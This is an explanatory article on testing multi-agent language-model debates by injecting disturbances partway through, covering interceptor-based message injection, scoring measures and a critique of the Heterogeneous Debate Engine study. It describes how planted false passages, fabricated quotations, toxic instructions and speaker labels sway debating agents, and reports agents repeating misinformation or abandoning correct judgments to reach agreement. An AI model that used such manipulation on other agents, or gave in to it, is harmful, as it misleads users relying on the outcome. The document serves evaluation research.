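# Testing whether multi-agent debates withstand a disturbance introduced partway through

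## What a mid-debate perturbation test is

A mid-debate perturbation test is an experiment on a multi-agent debate, in which two or more language models take turns debating a question and read one another's messages. Often the experimenter assigns each model a position to defend. Partway through, the experimenter deliberately changes something in what the models read, such as a fact about the case. This change is the perturbation. The rest of the debate shows whether the models' arguments stay relevant and whether each model still defends the position it started with.

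Two studies from Warsaw University of Technology apply the full method. In *Heterogeneous Debate Engine*, Masłowski and Chudziak (2026) staged debates between philosophers for teaching ethics and disturbed a few of the debates. *Decoupling Thought from Speech* (2026), by the same researchers, covers 270 debates about simulated crises.

### Agents and the program that connects them

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text to follow it. An agent is a language model working on a task over many steps; the software developer Simon Willison defines it as a model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A debating agent, however, may have no tools beyond a search through a small library, and an outside program runs the loop. The model keeps no memory of the debate between turns, so the program must resend the full history each time.

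LangGraph, which runs the debates in both Warsaw studies, is one such program. Its documentation, LangChain's *Graph API*, describes three parts. The state is a shared record. Nodes are functions that read the state, do some work and return an update. Edges determine which node runs next. In a two-sided debate, the state holds a list of messages, with each new message added at the end. Each debater is a node, and the edges pass control back and forth until the last turn. One extra node can introduce a perturbation by adding a message to the list at a chosen moment. The injection point is the turn and the place in the flow of messages where the change enters.

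The program builds one request for each turn. The prompts printed in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) show a typical layout: the transcript so far, the agent's earlier notes from a private scratchpad, then instructions on the answer's format. The model returns a new scratchpad entry, a sentence or two on why it is sending the message, the message itself, and a flag for whether the message is the final policy. The agents that Qian (2026) studied in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* also produce several outputs at once: a reply, a label for how far they agree with the argument they are answering, a choice among fixed options, and a statement of position. Only the reply enters later turns, so a tester can read more of the debate than any debater can.

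A turn is one agent's message, and a round is complete when every agent has spoken once. Debaters can alternate or write at the same time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had both sides write at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds, because speaking second can give a debater an advantage. This choice also affects a perturbation test, because in an alternating debate one agent sees the disturbance first and the other sees it together with its opponent's reaction.

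Long transcripts can also exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) found in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* that some of their debates had silently passed this limit. Fixing the problem moved debate from 1.8 points behind a rival method to level with it. An agent that seems to lose track of the argument late in a debate may not have received all of the earlier text.

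### Giving an agent a doctrine

A doctrine is the body of principles an agent is to defend, such as utilitarianism or a policy for handling blackouts. The simplest way to give an agent a doctrine is to write it into the prompt, which is sent again with every request. Role instructions can be very short. The critic in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gets five brief sentences telling it to find the flaws in an opponent's answer and produce a better one. Ferreira and colleagues set up personas in the same way, including a Zen master who communicates in koans.

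A fixed instruction can weaken as the transcript around it grows. In *ID-RAG*, Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent's core traits become diluted as its record of events lengthens, which they call identity drift. Drift in general is gradual movement away from the question or the assigned role, with or without a perturbation. Their remedy is a form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant material and adds it to the prompt before the model writes. They store the identity outside the conversation, as a graph of beliefs, traits and values. At each step, the agent's program turns the current situation into a search query, fetches the matching entries, and rewrites them as sentences such as "Alice is politically Conservative". In their notation, the agent's action is A = Π(WM ⊕ K), where WM is the working memory the agent would have without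 this retrieval, K is the retrieved identity, ⊕ joins the two, and Π is the language model.

Masłowski and Chudziak adapted this for their philosophers, whose graphs have 34 entries on average, including about six core beliefs marked as unchangeable. They added a filter that deletes anything in K that conflicts with the philosopher's prohibitions, such as a ban on reducing morality to calculation, before K reaches the prompt. In the full version of their crisis system, a private planning step anticipates the opponents' worst counter-argument, retrieves the relevant principles and writes a strategy. The next step receives this strategy and composes the public message without retrieving any doctrine itself.

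### What the debates are for

The purpose of a debate determines what should count as withstanding a disturbance. One purpose is to get better answers, so agents answer separately, read one another's reasoning, revise and vote. Across 23 small models, Ferreira and colleagues found that debate was 3 to 7 points more accurate than a single agent on tasks that left room for improvement. But a majority vote over nine independent answers, which takes the same number of generations, was at least as accurate.

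Debate can also help an overseer who could not settle a question alone. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, human overseers picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Weaker language models in the same role gained little in most settings and sometimes became less accurate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate helped machine overseers in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the overseer at telling right answers from wrong, and the overseer checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them.

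In teaching, the purpose of a debate is the argument itself. *ARGSBASE*, a system by Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib (2026), lets a user argue with several models while a moderator agent assigns the roles and manages the turns. Simulations of policy disputes also depend on the roles. *KITA AI* (2026) bases each stakeholder on a value system and derives a consensus from the resulting graph of arguments. The Warsaw crisis debates set three doctrines against one another: maximize the survival of core nodes, veto any instrumental sacrifice, or put the order of the system first. A stakeholder that quietly changes sides spoils such a simulation, though changing sides may be the purpose of a debate held to find the right answer.

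### One trolley debate with four endings

In an invented debate of ten turns, a Kantian agent and a utilitarian agent argue about whether a bystander should pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to a side track, where it will kill one. The Kantian speaks on the odd turns, and its brief is to treat no person as a quantity in a sum and to leave the lever alone. Real Kantians disagree about the lever, so the tester has to write one reading into the brief. The utilitarian's brief is to choose whatever produces the most welfare, which here means the fewest deaths. The agents spend the first three turns on the expected arguments. Just before turn 4, the program adds a message from the moderator saying that the person on the side track is a surgeon, and that six patients will die this week unless she operates on them.

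Suppose the utilitarian recalculates and concludes that the bystander should not pull the lever, because doing so would now lead to seven deaths and save five people. At turn 5, the Kantian replies that the six patients were never the reason for sparing the surgeon. At turn 6, the utilitarian points out that the surgeon changed the numbers but not the principle, and that the bystander should still pull the lever if an ordinary person is on the side track. The last four turns return to the original dilemma.

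The agents could also keep discussing the surgeon. The Kantian asks whether anyone may rank lives by how many others depend on them, and the utilitarian asks how certain a forecast about six patients has to be before it counts. They keep answering each other through turn 10 and never return to the original case.

The debaters may instead stop arguing. For example, the utilitarian remarks on the shortage of surgeons, the Kantian agrees that medical training takes years, and by turn 8 they are thanking each other for the discussion.

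The last ending is harder to catch because the Kantian agent starts counting lives while still writing fluently in Kant's vocabulary. The utilitarian agent calculates as before. At turn 5, the Kantian says that duty toward humanity requires protecting the surgeon, since six patients depend on her. By turn 7, both agents have returned to the original lever question, and the Kantian argues for pulling it because respect for persons weighs more heavily when there are five of them.

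Three measures distinguish these endings. Recovery is a return to the original question, or to the earlier quality of argument, after the perturbation. Coherence is the degree to which the arguments in later turns stay relevant, consistent and responsive. Doctrinal accuracy is the share of an agent's turns that apply its assigned doctrine correctly. In the table, the scores cover turns 4 to 10, recovery is 1 if the debate returns to the original lever question, and doctrinal accuracy is averaged over the two agents.

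| Ending | Recovery | Coherence | Doctrinal accuracy | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to the lever | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Stays with the surgeon | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Falls apart | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Kantian starts counting lives | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 |

The average ranks the debate in which one side abandoned its doctrine above the debate in which both sides performed their roles on a new question. A strict scorer would lower the Kantian's coherence score because the Kantian contradicts its own turns 1 and 3, but the ranking holds unless that score falls to 0.5.

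Counting words would not show that the Kantian has abandoned its position either. A turn mentions any claim that appears in it, but asserts only the claims the agent puts forward as its own. The Kantian's turn 5 mentions the six patients in both the first and last endings, but it dismisses them as a reason in the first and asserts that they are one in the last. Real readers have missed this kind of error. Masłowski and Chudziak found that a single tutoring agent, working from philosophers' texts without an assigned identity, had presented a Kantian defense of pulling the lever. None of the students who used that tutor identified the error, though there were only five of them.

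Correctness of the final answer is a fourth property, and the lever question has no agreed answer to check against. Someone convinced that the bystander should pull the lever would rate the last ending highest, because both agents finish on that side. When an answer key exists, it is easy to see that correctness is separate from adherence to doctrine. Carro and colleagues assigned one debater in every debate a false statement, and that debater does its job perfectly by arguing, coherently and in role, for something untrue. Roles can also reduce accuracy. When Ferreira and colleagues gave three agents nearly identical personas, accuracy fell by 4.3 points on grade-school mathematics and by 7.3 on common-sense questions. Those were small models with odd styles of reasoning, so the figures may not apply to large models with ethical doctrines.

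### When an agent ought to move

An agent sometimes has to change its verdict to pass this test. In the surgeon case, the utilitarian reverses its verdict at turn 4 because it is applying its doctrine faithfully, and it would have failed if it had kept recommending the lever.

An agent with no doctrine to defend has even more reason to change its position when it meets a sound argument. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) ran debates on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, where every position is right or wrong. Agents seldom abandoned a wrong majority view, yet these reversals contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change. One weak model corrected itself in only 3.6% of the cases where it began in a wrong majority, compared with 34.4% for the best model. Agents that followed well-reasoned arguments ended up right more than 90% of the time,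 while the rate for those that did not was mostly below 55%. Another language model rated the arguments, and able reasoners may get puzzles right for other reasons, so the gap overstates the effect of following good arguments.

Giving way can do as much damage. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, found that in debates aimed at consensus, a strong agent paired with a weaker one would drop a correct judgment to reach agreement early. They draw on a distinction from the study of human argument between a persuasion dialogue, in which each party tries to win the other over to its own thesis, and an inquiry, in which the parties work together to establish whether something is true. An agent with an assigned doctrine is in a persuasion dialogue, so a tester who scores it as if it were conducting an inquiry will penalize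 it for following instructions.

Qian points out that on matters of opinion, whether an agent keeps or changes its answer does not necessarily show whether it is right. Qian's agents rarely changed their choices, with the last matching the first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. But the tone of the instructions had a large effect on what they said. Strong agreement appeared in at least 70.7% of replies under friendly instructions and at most 19.3% under hostile ones. Agents like these would look very resilient in a perturbation test that checked only their final answers.

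### From injection to inference

A test starts with the injection, a change whose content and timing the tester chooses. The program records every message that follows, along with any private notes. The record is then scored for recovery, coherence and doctrinal accuracy by a keyword count, a human reader or a judge. A judge is a language model that scores turns or whole debates against written criteria.

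*Stay Focused* (2025) documents that debates drift even without a disturbance, so the scores mean little without a comparison. The natural one is a clean run, a debate with the same set-up and no perturbation. The final step is to infer from the debates at hand how such agents behave in general, which depends on counting observations correctly. The unit of analysis, the thing that counts as one observation, is normally the whole debate, so each ending of the trolley debate would add only one observation. The seven turns after the surgeon's arrival are not independent, because each agent reads the turns before its own. A Kantian that has started counting lives at turn 5 will probably still be counting them at turn 9.

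## Choosing and injecting the perturbation

The surgeon in the trolley debate changed a fact. The tester could also have changed the question, the resources at stake, the tone, a participant's honesty or the delivery of a message. Each kind of change calls for a different response from the debaters. The tester should write down what counts as a good response before running any debates, because the choice of score depends on it.

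| What changes | Example in the trolley debate | Good response | Score that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | The moderator asks whether pushing someone is worse than pulling a lever | Answer from the assigned doctrine, then return to the lever | Recovery and doctrinal accuracy |
| A fact | The person on the side track is a surgeon | Use the fact if the doctrine makes it relevant, and otherwise explain why it is not | Doctrinal accuracy |
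| The resources at stake | A second trolley appears, and the bystander can divert only one | Apply the same principle to the harder choice | Doctrinal accuracy, and coherence on the new situation |
| The tone | The utilitarian starts insulting the Kantian | Argue as before, without retaliating or giving in | Coherence and doctrinal accuracy |
| A participant's honesty | The utilitarian invents a quotation from Kant | Challenge the quotation, or refuse to rely on it | Share of the other agent's turns that assert the false claim |
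| The delivery of a message | Half of the Kantian's turn goes missing | Ask for the rest, or answer only what arrived | Coherence |

A change to the facts or resources can be temporary or permanent. If the moderator asks the debaters to suppose something for a moment, they should return to the original case afterwards. In a crisis simulation like the Warsaw one, a shock may change the situation permanently, and an agent that goes back to relying on a failed generator has made a mistake that a recovery score would reward.

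How debaters should respond to a new fact also depends on who introduces it. The moderator decides what is true in an invented dilemma, so if the moderator adds the surgeon, the debaters should accept the addition. A debater can't change the facts, so its opponent should check its claims against the original description.

Some scores fail to detect some kinds of damage. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, inserted 13 kinds of error into scientific problems that single agents solved over 3 to 13 turns. Errors in the evidence, such as altered data, reduced the share of problems solved correctly by an average of 21.7 percentage points across eight models. The share of turns in which the agent moved the task forward fell by only 1.2 points. The agents kept working smoothly from bad data, much as a debate can stay coherent after one side has accepted something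 false.

Tone has had less attention. In *The High Cost of Incivility* (2025), a program picked one of two debaters at random and instructed it to be toxic, with insults and contempt at the heaviest level. The other debater stayed neutral, and in a control group both debaters were neutral. A follow-up with more models, *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026), found that toxic agents needed significantly fewer rounds to convince their opponents. In a debate between doctrines, that would be a failure by the neutral agent, since an insult gives it no reason to change its mind. These agents were toxic from the start, so a test that introduces toxicity mid-debate would have to switch the instructions between turns.

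Testers need to be careful when scoring honesty, because an agent can spread a falsehood without lying. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave some debating agents a false passage that supported a wrong answer, but didn't tell any agent to deceive. Testers can still score an agent misled in this way on its reasoning. If they tell an agent to lie, however, it is only following instructions, so they should score the other participants.

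### The Heterogeneous Debate Engine

In the Heterogeneous Debate Engine (HDE), Masłowski and Chudziak set two teams of two philosophers against each other. Teammates first confer and agree on a position. A moderator agent then uses Socratic questioning to probe the gaps in their reasoning. The main debate lasts ten turns, with one philosopher speaking per turn, and a new question is introduced at turn 4. The remaining six turns show how the philosophers cope with it. If the four speak in rotation, two get only one turn to recover.

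There are three injected questions. The first is whether pulling a lever differs morally from physically pushing someone. The second follows a reminder that tyrants have claimed to act for the greater good: "Does utilitarian logic risk justifying atrocities?" The third is whether the calculation changes if the five people are convicted murderers and the one is a scientist who cures cancer. The first is a related question, the second challenges utilitarianism, and the third changes the facts of the case, but HDE scores all three in the same way.

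Masłowski and Chudziak put each question to two systems, for a total of six debates. In the heterogeneous system, Aristotle and Aquinas faced the utilitarians Mill and Bentham. In the homogeneous system, Aristotle and Plato faced Aquinas and Augustine, and all four argued from virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express.

The tyrant question therefore challenges two of the four speakers in the mixed team and none in the team of virtue ethicists. Mill and Bentham have to defend themselves, which gives them a reason to keep talking about harm and the greater good. The four virtue ethicists can agree that utilitarianism is dangerous and move on. The scientist question is also uneven, because only the utilitarians were calculating anything. The same questions disturb the two systems by different amounts, which weakens the comparison behind HDE's main result, that the mixed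 teams stayed coherent and the virtue ethicists did not.

A fairer design would match the perturbations by target instead of by wording. The moderator could ask the virtue ethicists whether admiration for great men has excused terrible acts. The two attacks may not be equally hard to answer, so it would be sensible to try both on single agents first and see how much each one changes their positions.

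### Injection as an algorithm

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied what happens when messages between agents get lost or damaged. Their agents worked together on tasks such as shopping on a website and repairing software, and did not debate. But their method of injection suits any system in which agents read one another's messages. A piece of code called an interceptor catches each message after the sender has written it and before the recipient reads it. It performs the operation φ(m, S) → (m′, S′), where m is the message, S is the relevant state of the system, and m′ and S′ are the versions that continue onward. For a debate, the steps would be:

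1. Before the run, choose the change, its settings and the injection point.
2. Let the sender finish its message, and hold the message back.
3. At the injection point, apply the change. Everywhere else, and throughout every clean run, pass the message through the same code unaltered.
4. Deliver the result, and save both the original and the delivered version.
5. Check the next agent's request to confirm that the change arrived. If the debate ended before the injection point, mark the perturbation as not applied.
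6. Let the agents continue live, so that each later turn responds to what they have actually read.

To add the surgeon, the program would replace an empty message with the moderator's announcement. Clean runs also go through the interceptor because its code may have side effects, such as a delay or a lost line break. If only the disturbed debates went through it, the tester could mistake those side effects for a response to the surgeon.

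The study covered more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks. Its main experiment scheduled a fault in 16,200 runs, and 15,882 of them received it. The other 318 never reached the message that would have triggered the interceptor, so including them would have meant scoring agents on faults they never encountered.

Among failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate signal that anything was wrong. The figure rose to 76.2% when part of a message's content was missing. In one such run, an agent assigned to verify the evidence accepted a well-formed message that lacked three required items. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the task also required supporting evidence. The percentages depend partly on that strict definition of success. Even so, a damaged argument would probably be harder to notice in a debate, where messages are free prose with no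 required fields.

Under faults, teams with a flat layout succeeded 53.0% of the time, compared with 3.3% for a sequential layout and 3.2% for a hierarchical one. The sequential layout passed information along a single chain, and the hierarchical one sent it through a supervisor. The flat layout had an extra route that carried the same evidence straight to the agent making the final decision. Nearly all of its advantage came from faults that occurred after the two routes had split. For earlier faults, the layouts differed by less than one percentage point.

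The percentages come from task workflows, so they are weak evidence about debates. The explanation may still apply to debates, because when every agent reads the full transcript, there is also more than one route to the same information. If the Kantian receives a garbled copy of the utilitarian's turn, it may find the intact argument in the next request.

How long a perturbation lasts and which agents see it depend on where the program makes the change. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can inject faults into messages between agents, calls to the language model and calls to other tools. In a debate, faults in calls to other tools would include altering a passage that a philosopher retrieves from its library. The tester must also choose between changing the shared transcript and changing one agent's copy. A change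 to the shared transcript appears in every later request to every agent, while a change to one agent's copy disappears at the next turn.

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) compared these options in a simpler setting, in which a model repeatedly received its own output. In loops that kept only the latest text, replacing that text with the injected passage changed the ending almost every time, since no other text was left. Showing the model the passage once without saving it changed the ending in 12% to 32% of runs. The gap between the two methods was smaller in loops that kept a growing transcript, as debates do, but was still 14 to 34 percentage points.

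A message can also arrive and have no effect. Becker and colleagues found that a misinformed agent stated the intended wrong answer in its first turn in only 30% to 64% of debates, even though they had used only passages that two judge models agreed would support that answer. A tester should report this rate but keep every debate in which the passage arrived. Resisting a false claim is one of the outcomes the test should detect, and leaving out the agents that resisted would make the whole group look more gullible than it was.

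### What the agents could have known

An agent may repeat a false claim without having ignored any evidence. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. It ran a case with a fault only after the same model had solved the clean version. For faults in the details of ordered items, the models solved the clean version in only 18 to 22 of the 30 cases. Without this rule, the study would have attributed unrelated failures to the fault.

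The faults took effect in 1,189 of 1,191 runs. In one type, the airline's system reported a flight change but had not changed the reservation, which the agent could discover by looking it up. The agent relied on the false report in 101 of the 141 runs in the main analysis. It had already seen the unchanged reservation in 17 of those 101 runs, and only these 17 bear on whether agents ignore evidence that the report is false. In another 27 it saw the reservation only afterwards, and in the other 57 it never saw it. DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on the report every time but never saw the reservation, so its runs don't show whether it would have ignored the evidence.

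A debate between doctrines needs both safeguards. The Kantian agent should first show, preferably in several runs without the disturbance, that it can defend not pulling the lever. Masłowski and Chudziak report no such runs, so a reader cannot tell whether the virtue ethicists would have stayed with the trolley problem if they had not been interrupted.

The agent should also have access to evidence against a false claim before it uses the claim. If the utilitarian says at turn 4 that there are three people on the main track, the opening message contradicts it, and the Kantian receives that message again with every request. A fabricated quotation from Kant is harder to catch, because the Kantian can expose it only if a search of its library returns the right passage or the model already knows the text well.

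He and colleagues also separate preventing an error from revising it later and repairing its effects. In 17 runs, the agent saw the unchanged reservation first and still relied on the false report, and in 14 of these it still endorsed the report at the end. When the evidence came afterwards, the agent had stopped endorsing the report by the end of 26 of the 27 runs. In a debate, the Kantian might accept a false claim at turn 5 and withdraw it at turn 9. This revises the error, but any argument the utilitarian built on the concession at turn 6 is still in the transcript.

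### Timing and speaking order

Studies of single agents disagree about when a disturbance does the most damage. Lyu and colleagues found that several kinds of error did more damage when they came later. A misleading suggestion about method reduced the share of problems solved by about 30.6 percentage points when it came early and 37.3 when it came late. In *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which covers tool-using agents, noise lowered most models' performance more in the middle of a task than at either end.

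A late disturbance leaves less time to recover, which may account for some of the damage that Lyu and colleagues measured. To separate the effect of lateness from that of lost recovery time, the tester can lengthen the debate when the injection comes later, so that the same number of turns always follows it. There should be enough of these turns for delayed failures to appear. In the same experiments, 74% of the failures caused by bad citations and 58% of those caused by altered data appeared only after at least two further turns. HDE could miss such failures because its four philosophers share six turns.

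Speaking order is a further complication. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) found that agents have more influence on the final answer when they speak first. Becker and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When the misinformed agent spoke last, peers who disagreed with it adopted its answer 24% to 62% of the time, compared with at most 17% when it spoke first. But peers who speak after the misinformed agent and still disagree have probably already read and rejected its answer, so they are the hardest to persuade. Both results are a reason to vary which agent encounters the perturbation first.

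### Strength

The length of the injected text is the easiest measure of strength, but relevance can matter more. In Kaplanski's experiments with growing transcripts, 200 tokens (about 150 words) of text written to fit the conversation changed the ending in 54% of runs. Coherent text on another subject, whatever its length, did so in only 22% to 26%, no more than the ordinary variation between undisturbed runs. When Becker and colleagues tested agents individually, a relevant false passage lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while meaningless filler of the same length lowered it by at most 6. Such filler can serve as a sham injection in the comparison runs.

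The number of agents exposed is another measure of a perturbation's size. In five-agent debates on common-sense questions, accuracy was between 75% and 87% when no agent had read a false passage, and between 37% and 58% when all five had.

A strong perturbation can still fade if the program trims the transcript. Some of Kaplanski's loops kept only the latest 12,000 characters, so the injected text was gone within 10 to 15 steps. With a 400-token injection, about 36% of these loops left their original pattern and were still away from it at the end, compared with about half of the loops that kept the full transcript. If a debate returns to the lever, it may have recovered from the surgeon perturbation, or the program may have trimmed the surgeon text. The last request of the debate will show whether that text was still included.

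### The apparent speaker

Models weigh the same text differently depending on who seems to have written it. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) showed three small models two conflicting answers, one labeled as the model's own earlier response and the other as a peer's. They then swapped the texts under the two labels. Labeling an answer as the model's own multiplied the odds that the model would choose it over the other answer by 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Moving the text to a different place in the prompt made almost no difference.

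Descriptions of the speaker also had an effect. Changing a peer's stated track record from poor to strong multiplied the odds that a model adopted its answer by between 1.8 and 6.7. Calling the peer a tenured professor instead of a member of the public multiplied them by 2.2 in one model and by less than 1.1 in the other two. A professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description.

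*When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) proposes removing such labels, so that agents judge arguments without knowing whose they are. This would be awkward in a debate between doctrines, because an agent needs to know which earlier turns it must stay consistent with. It is easier to have the same speaker introduce the disturbance in every debate the tester wants to compare. HDE's tyrant question comes from outside both teams, and Mill might treat it differently if it came from Aquinas, whom he is there to refute.

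### Repeated shocks

Repeating a perturbation adds the most harm when the first instance leaves room for performance to fall further. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, one misleading suggestion about method reduced the share of problems solved by 44.8 percentage points, and three reduced it by 72.5. A single false claim that a correlation showed causation reduced it by 87.7 points, and making the claim three times increased the loss only to 90.1.

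Repeated text may be a weaker perturbation than varied text. When Kaplanski injected 1,500 tokens or more, a single repeated passage pushed 54% to 58% of loops away from their original pattern and kept them away until the end of the run, compared with 74% to 79% for the same amount of varied text.

A second disturbance can also prevent recovery from the first. Zhou and colleagues tested a safeguard that rejected corrupted evidence and fetched it again. In the sequential layout, all 18 runs recovered when the fault affected only the first delivery, but none did when it also affected the replacement. If the moderator mentions the surgeon at turn 4 and again at turn 7, the debaters have three turns to recover from the first announcement before the second, and the scores for turns 8 to 10 reflect both. The tester should treat the two announcements as one perturbation with a fixed spacing, and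 run separate debates with a single announcement for comparison.

### What to record for each injection

- The exact text that the agents received, and the original if the change replaced or altered a message.
- The type of perturbation, whether it was temporary or permanent, and the response that the tester had decided to count as good.
- The turn, the place in the request, and the order in which the agents read it.
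- Whether the change went into the shared transcript or one agent's copy, and which later requests still contained it.
- The apparent speaker, including any description of that speaker's role, expertise or record.
- The length in tokens, the number of agents exposed, and the number and spacing of any repeats.
- Which agents' doctrines the perturbation attacked.
- How each agent performed on the same question in clean runs.
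- Any evidence against the injected claim, and the turn at which each agent first saw it.
- Whether the change arrived, and the reason if it did not.
- The first turn in which each agent mentioned the injected claim, the first in which it asserted it, and any turn in which it took the claim back.
- The number of turns that followed the injection.

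## Measuring recovery and coherence

The cheapest way to check whether a debate has returned to its question is to count words. Masłowski and Chudziak drew up a list of base keywords from the trolley problem, such as "trolley", "lever", "five", "one" and "death". They counted a turn as recovered if it contained at least three of them. Their recovery score, System Argumentative Resilience (SysAR), is

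SysAR = 1 / (number of turns from the injection to the first recovered turn)

or 0 if none of the six turns after the injection qualifies. A debate that returns to the trolley on the next turn scores 1, and one that takes two turns scores 0.5.

Their coherence score, Argumentative Coherence (ArCo), uses a wider list of keywords, because a turn about the injected question also counts as coherent:

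ArCo = (later turns with at least three words from the wider list) / (all later turns)

The table gives both scores for the six HDE debates, three between virtue ethicists and utilitarians (the mixed system) and three among virtue ethicists alone.

| Injected question | Mixed: SysAR | Mixed: ArCo | Virtue ethicists: SysAR | Virtue ethicists: ArCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing someone or pulling a lever | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
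| Tyrants and the greater good | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Five murderers and one scientist | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Mean | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

Two of the mixed debates have a SysAR of 0 and an ArCo of 1. By these measures, the philosophers never returned to the trolley but said something relevant in every turn. Masłowski and Chudziak call this a graceful failure, and they call a debate that scores 0 on both measures a catastrophic one. It is debatable whether the graceful kind is a failure, because none of the three injected questions asks the philosophers to return to the original case, and a question such as whether tyrants have abused utilitarian logic presumably calls for an answer.

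The means are based on very little data. The 0.17 in the table comes from one debate that recovered on the second turn and two that never recovered, but a single debate that recovered on the sixth turn would also score 0.17. The virtue ethicists' mean ArCo of 0.06 comes from one turn out of 18. Each cell has only one debate, so chance may also have affected the results.

Taking a reciprocal also makes the SysAR scale uneven. Recovering on the second turn instead of the first lowers the score by 0.5, while recovering on the sixth instead of the fifth lowers it by only 0.03. Reporting the number of turns to recovery would be clearer, with "not within six turns" as a separate result.

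Masłowski and Chudziak report that the virtue ethicists often drifted into arguments about faith and reason. They attribute this to the two teams sharing an ethical framework but disagreeing about method, since one worked from ancient philosophy and the other from Christian theology. That seems plausible, but an argument between Aristotle and Aquinas about faith and reason can still be coherent. An ArCo of 0 means that the debate left the listed subjects, not that the speakers contradicted themselves or stopped answering one another.

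### Fooling a word count

The invented turns below show what the word count misses. Their counts use the five base keywords that Masłowski and Chudziak give as examples.

| Invented turn | Keywords | Score | What a reader would say |
|---|---|---|---|
| "One death is worse than five, five are worse than one, and so the lever is both right and wrong." | one, death, five, lever | Recovered | Incoherent |
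| "I would rather leave the trolley, the lever and the five behind and ask whether faith can correct reason." | trolley, lever, five | Recovered | Leaving the question |
| "The five are murderers and the one is a scientist, so his death would be the greater loss." | five, one, death | Recovered | Answering the injected question |
| "Nobody may steer a runaway tram toward the worker on the side track, however many people that would save." | none | Not recovered | Back on the original question |

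The speaker in the second row mentions the trolley only to drop it, and a word count doesn't distinguish mentioning a topic from discussing it.

Some of the keywords are also too common. "One" is among the most frequent words in English, and philosophers often use it as a pronoun, so a Kantian agent that writes "one ought to" already has one of the three keywords it needs. The sentence "One could take the trolley to the museum at five" passes. Long turns pass more easily than short ones because the threshold is the same for both. If the program searches for strings of letters instead of whole words, it will also find "one" in "someone" and "lever" in "clever".

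A perturbation can also contain the keywords used to detect recovery. HDE's question about pushing contains "lever", and its question about the scientist contains "five" and "one". Suppose Mill answers the question about pushing by saying that pulling the lever and pushing a man both trade one life for five. That turn contains three base keywords and counts as recovered, although Mill has only answered the moderator's question. The one recovery in HDE's results followed the question about pushing, so the score doesn't establish whether the philosophers returned to the original dilemma. Removing the injected text's words from the base list would leave the list for a debate about a lever without "lever". It would be better to write perturbations in different vocabulary and have a person read a sample of turns, noting which question each one addresses.

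The wider list may suit some philosophers more than others. Mill and Bentham talk about harm, outcomes and the number of lives, while Augustine might discuss the same dilemma in terms of will, love and sin. Masłowski and Chudziak do not print the full list, so readers cannot check this, but another of their experiments gives some reason to suspect it. To test the parts of HDE separately, they ran eight more disturbed debates, with Kant and Aquinas against Mill and Bentham. ArCo was 1.00 in all eight, even when they switched off both the identity retrieval and the profiles of opponents' weaknesses. ArCo was therefore 1.00 in all eleven debates with Mill and Bentham, and no higher than 0.17 in the three without them.

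Utilitarians may keep a debate on topic, or they may score well because the list contains their vocabulary. Scores for the three turns before the injection would help distinguish these explanations. If the virtue ethicists already scored low while plainly discussing the trolley, the problem would be the list.

Masłowski and Chudziak first defined ArCo by the time until the first coherent turn, and they say they changed the definition to capture the quality of the debate more clearly. The new version is better because one lucky turn no longer decides the score. However, they do not say whether they had seen the results when they made the change, and researchers who revise a measure after seeing results can fit the measure to those results.

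In this case, the change probably did not reverse the comparison, though publishing both versions would have removed the doubt. If the old version was a reciprocal like SysAR, each mixed debate would have scored 1.00. The virtue ethicists' only coherent turn would have given its debate a score between 0.17 and 1.00, depending on when it came, and their mean would have been between 0.06 and 0.33.

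### Following the answer

If a question has a known answer, the tester can collect the group's answer after every round and see whether it gets better or worse. *Stay Focused* turns this into a measure called FOCUS:

FOCUS(r) = M(ŷ(r), y) − M(ŷ(r−1), y)

Here ŷ(r) is the group's answer after round r, y is the correct answer, and M is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the two match. The tester keeps a running total of the changes in score from round to round. A negative total means the debate has drifted. The debate has recovered if the total later climbs back to zero or above, because the answer is then at least as good as before the decline. For example, if the answers after four rounds score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the changes are −1, 0 and +1, so the debate has drifted and then recovered.

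This study shows how much agents drift when nothing disturbs the debate. Three agents with different expert personas debated for seven rounds and voted on a solution at the end of each round. In the main experiments, all three ran on Llama 3.1 70B.

| Task | Debates that drifted at some point | Share of those that recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing a sentence | 88.6% | 19.8% |
| Translating a sentence | 76.3% | 8.5% |
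| Summarizing a news article | 74.6% | 19.0% |
| Following precise instructions | 20.8% | 44.7% |
| Filling a blank using common sense | 14.9% | 39.4% |
| Solving algebra word problems | 8.4% | 39.1% |
| Answering questions that need several steps | 6.6% | 18.5% |

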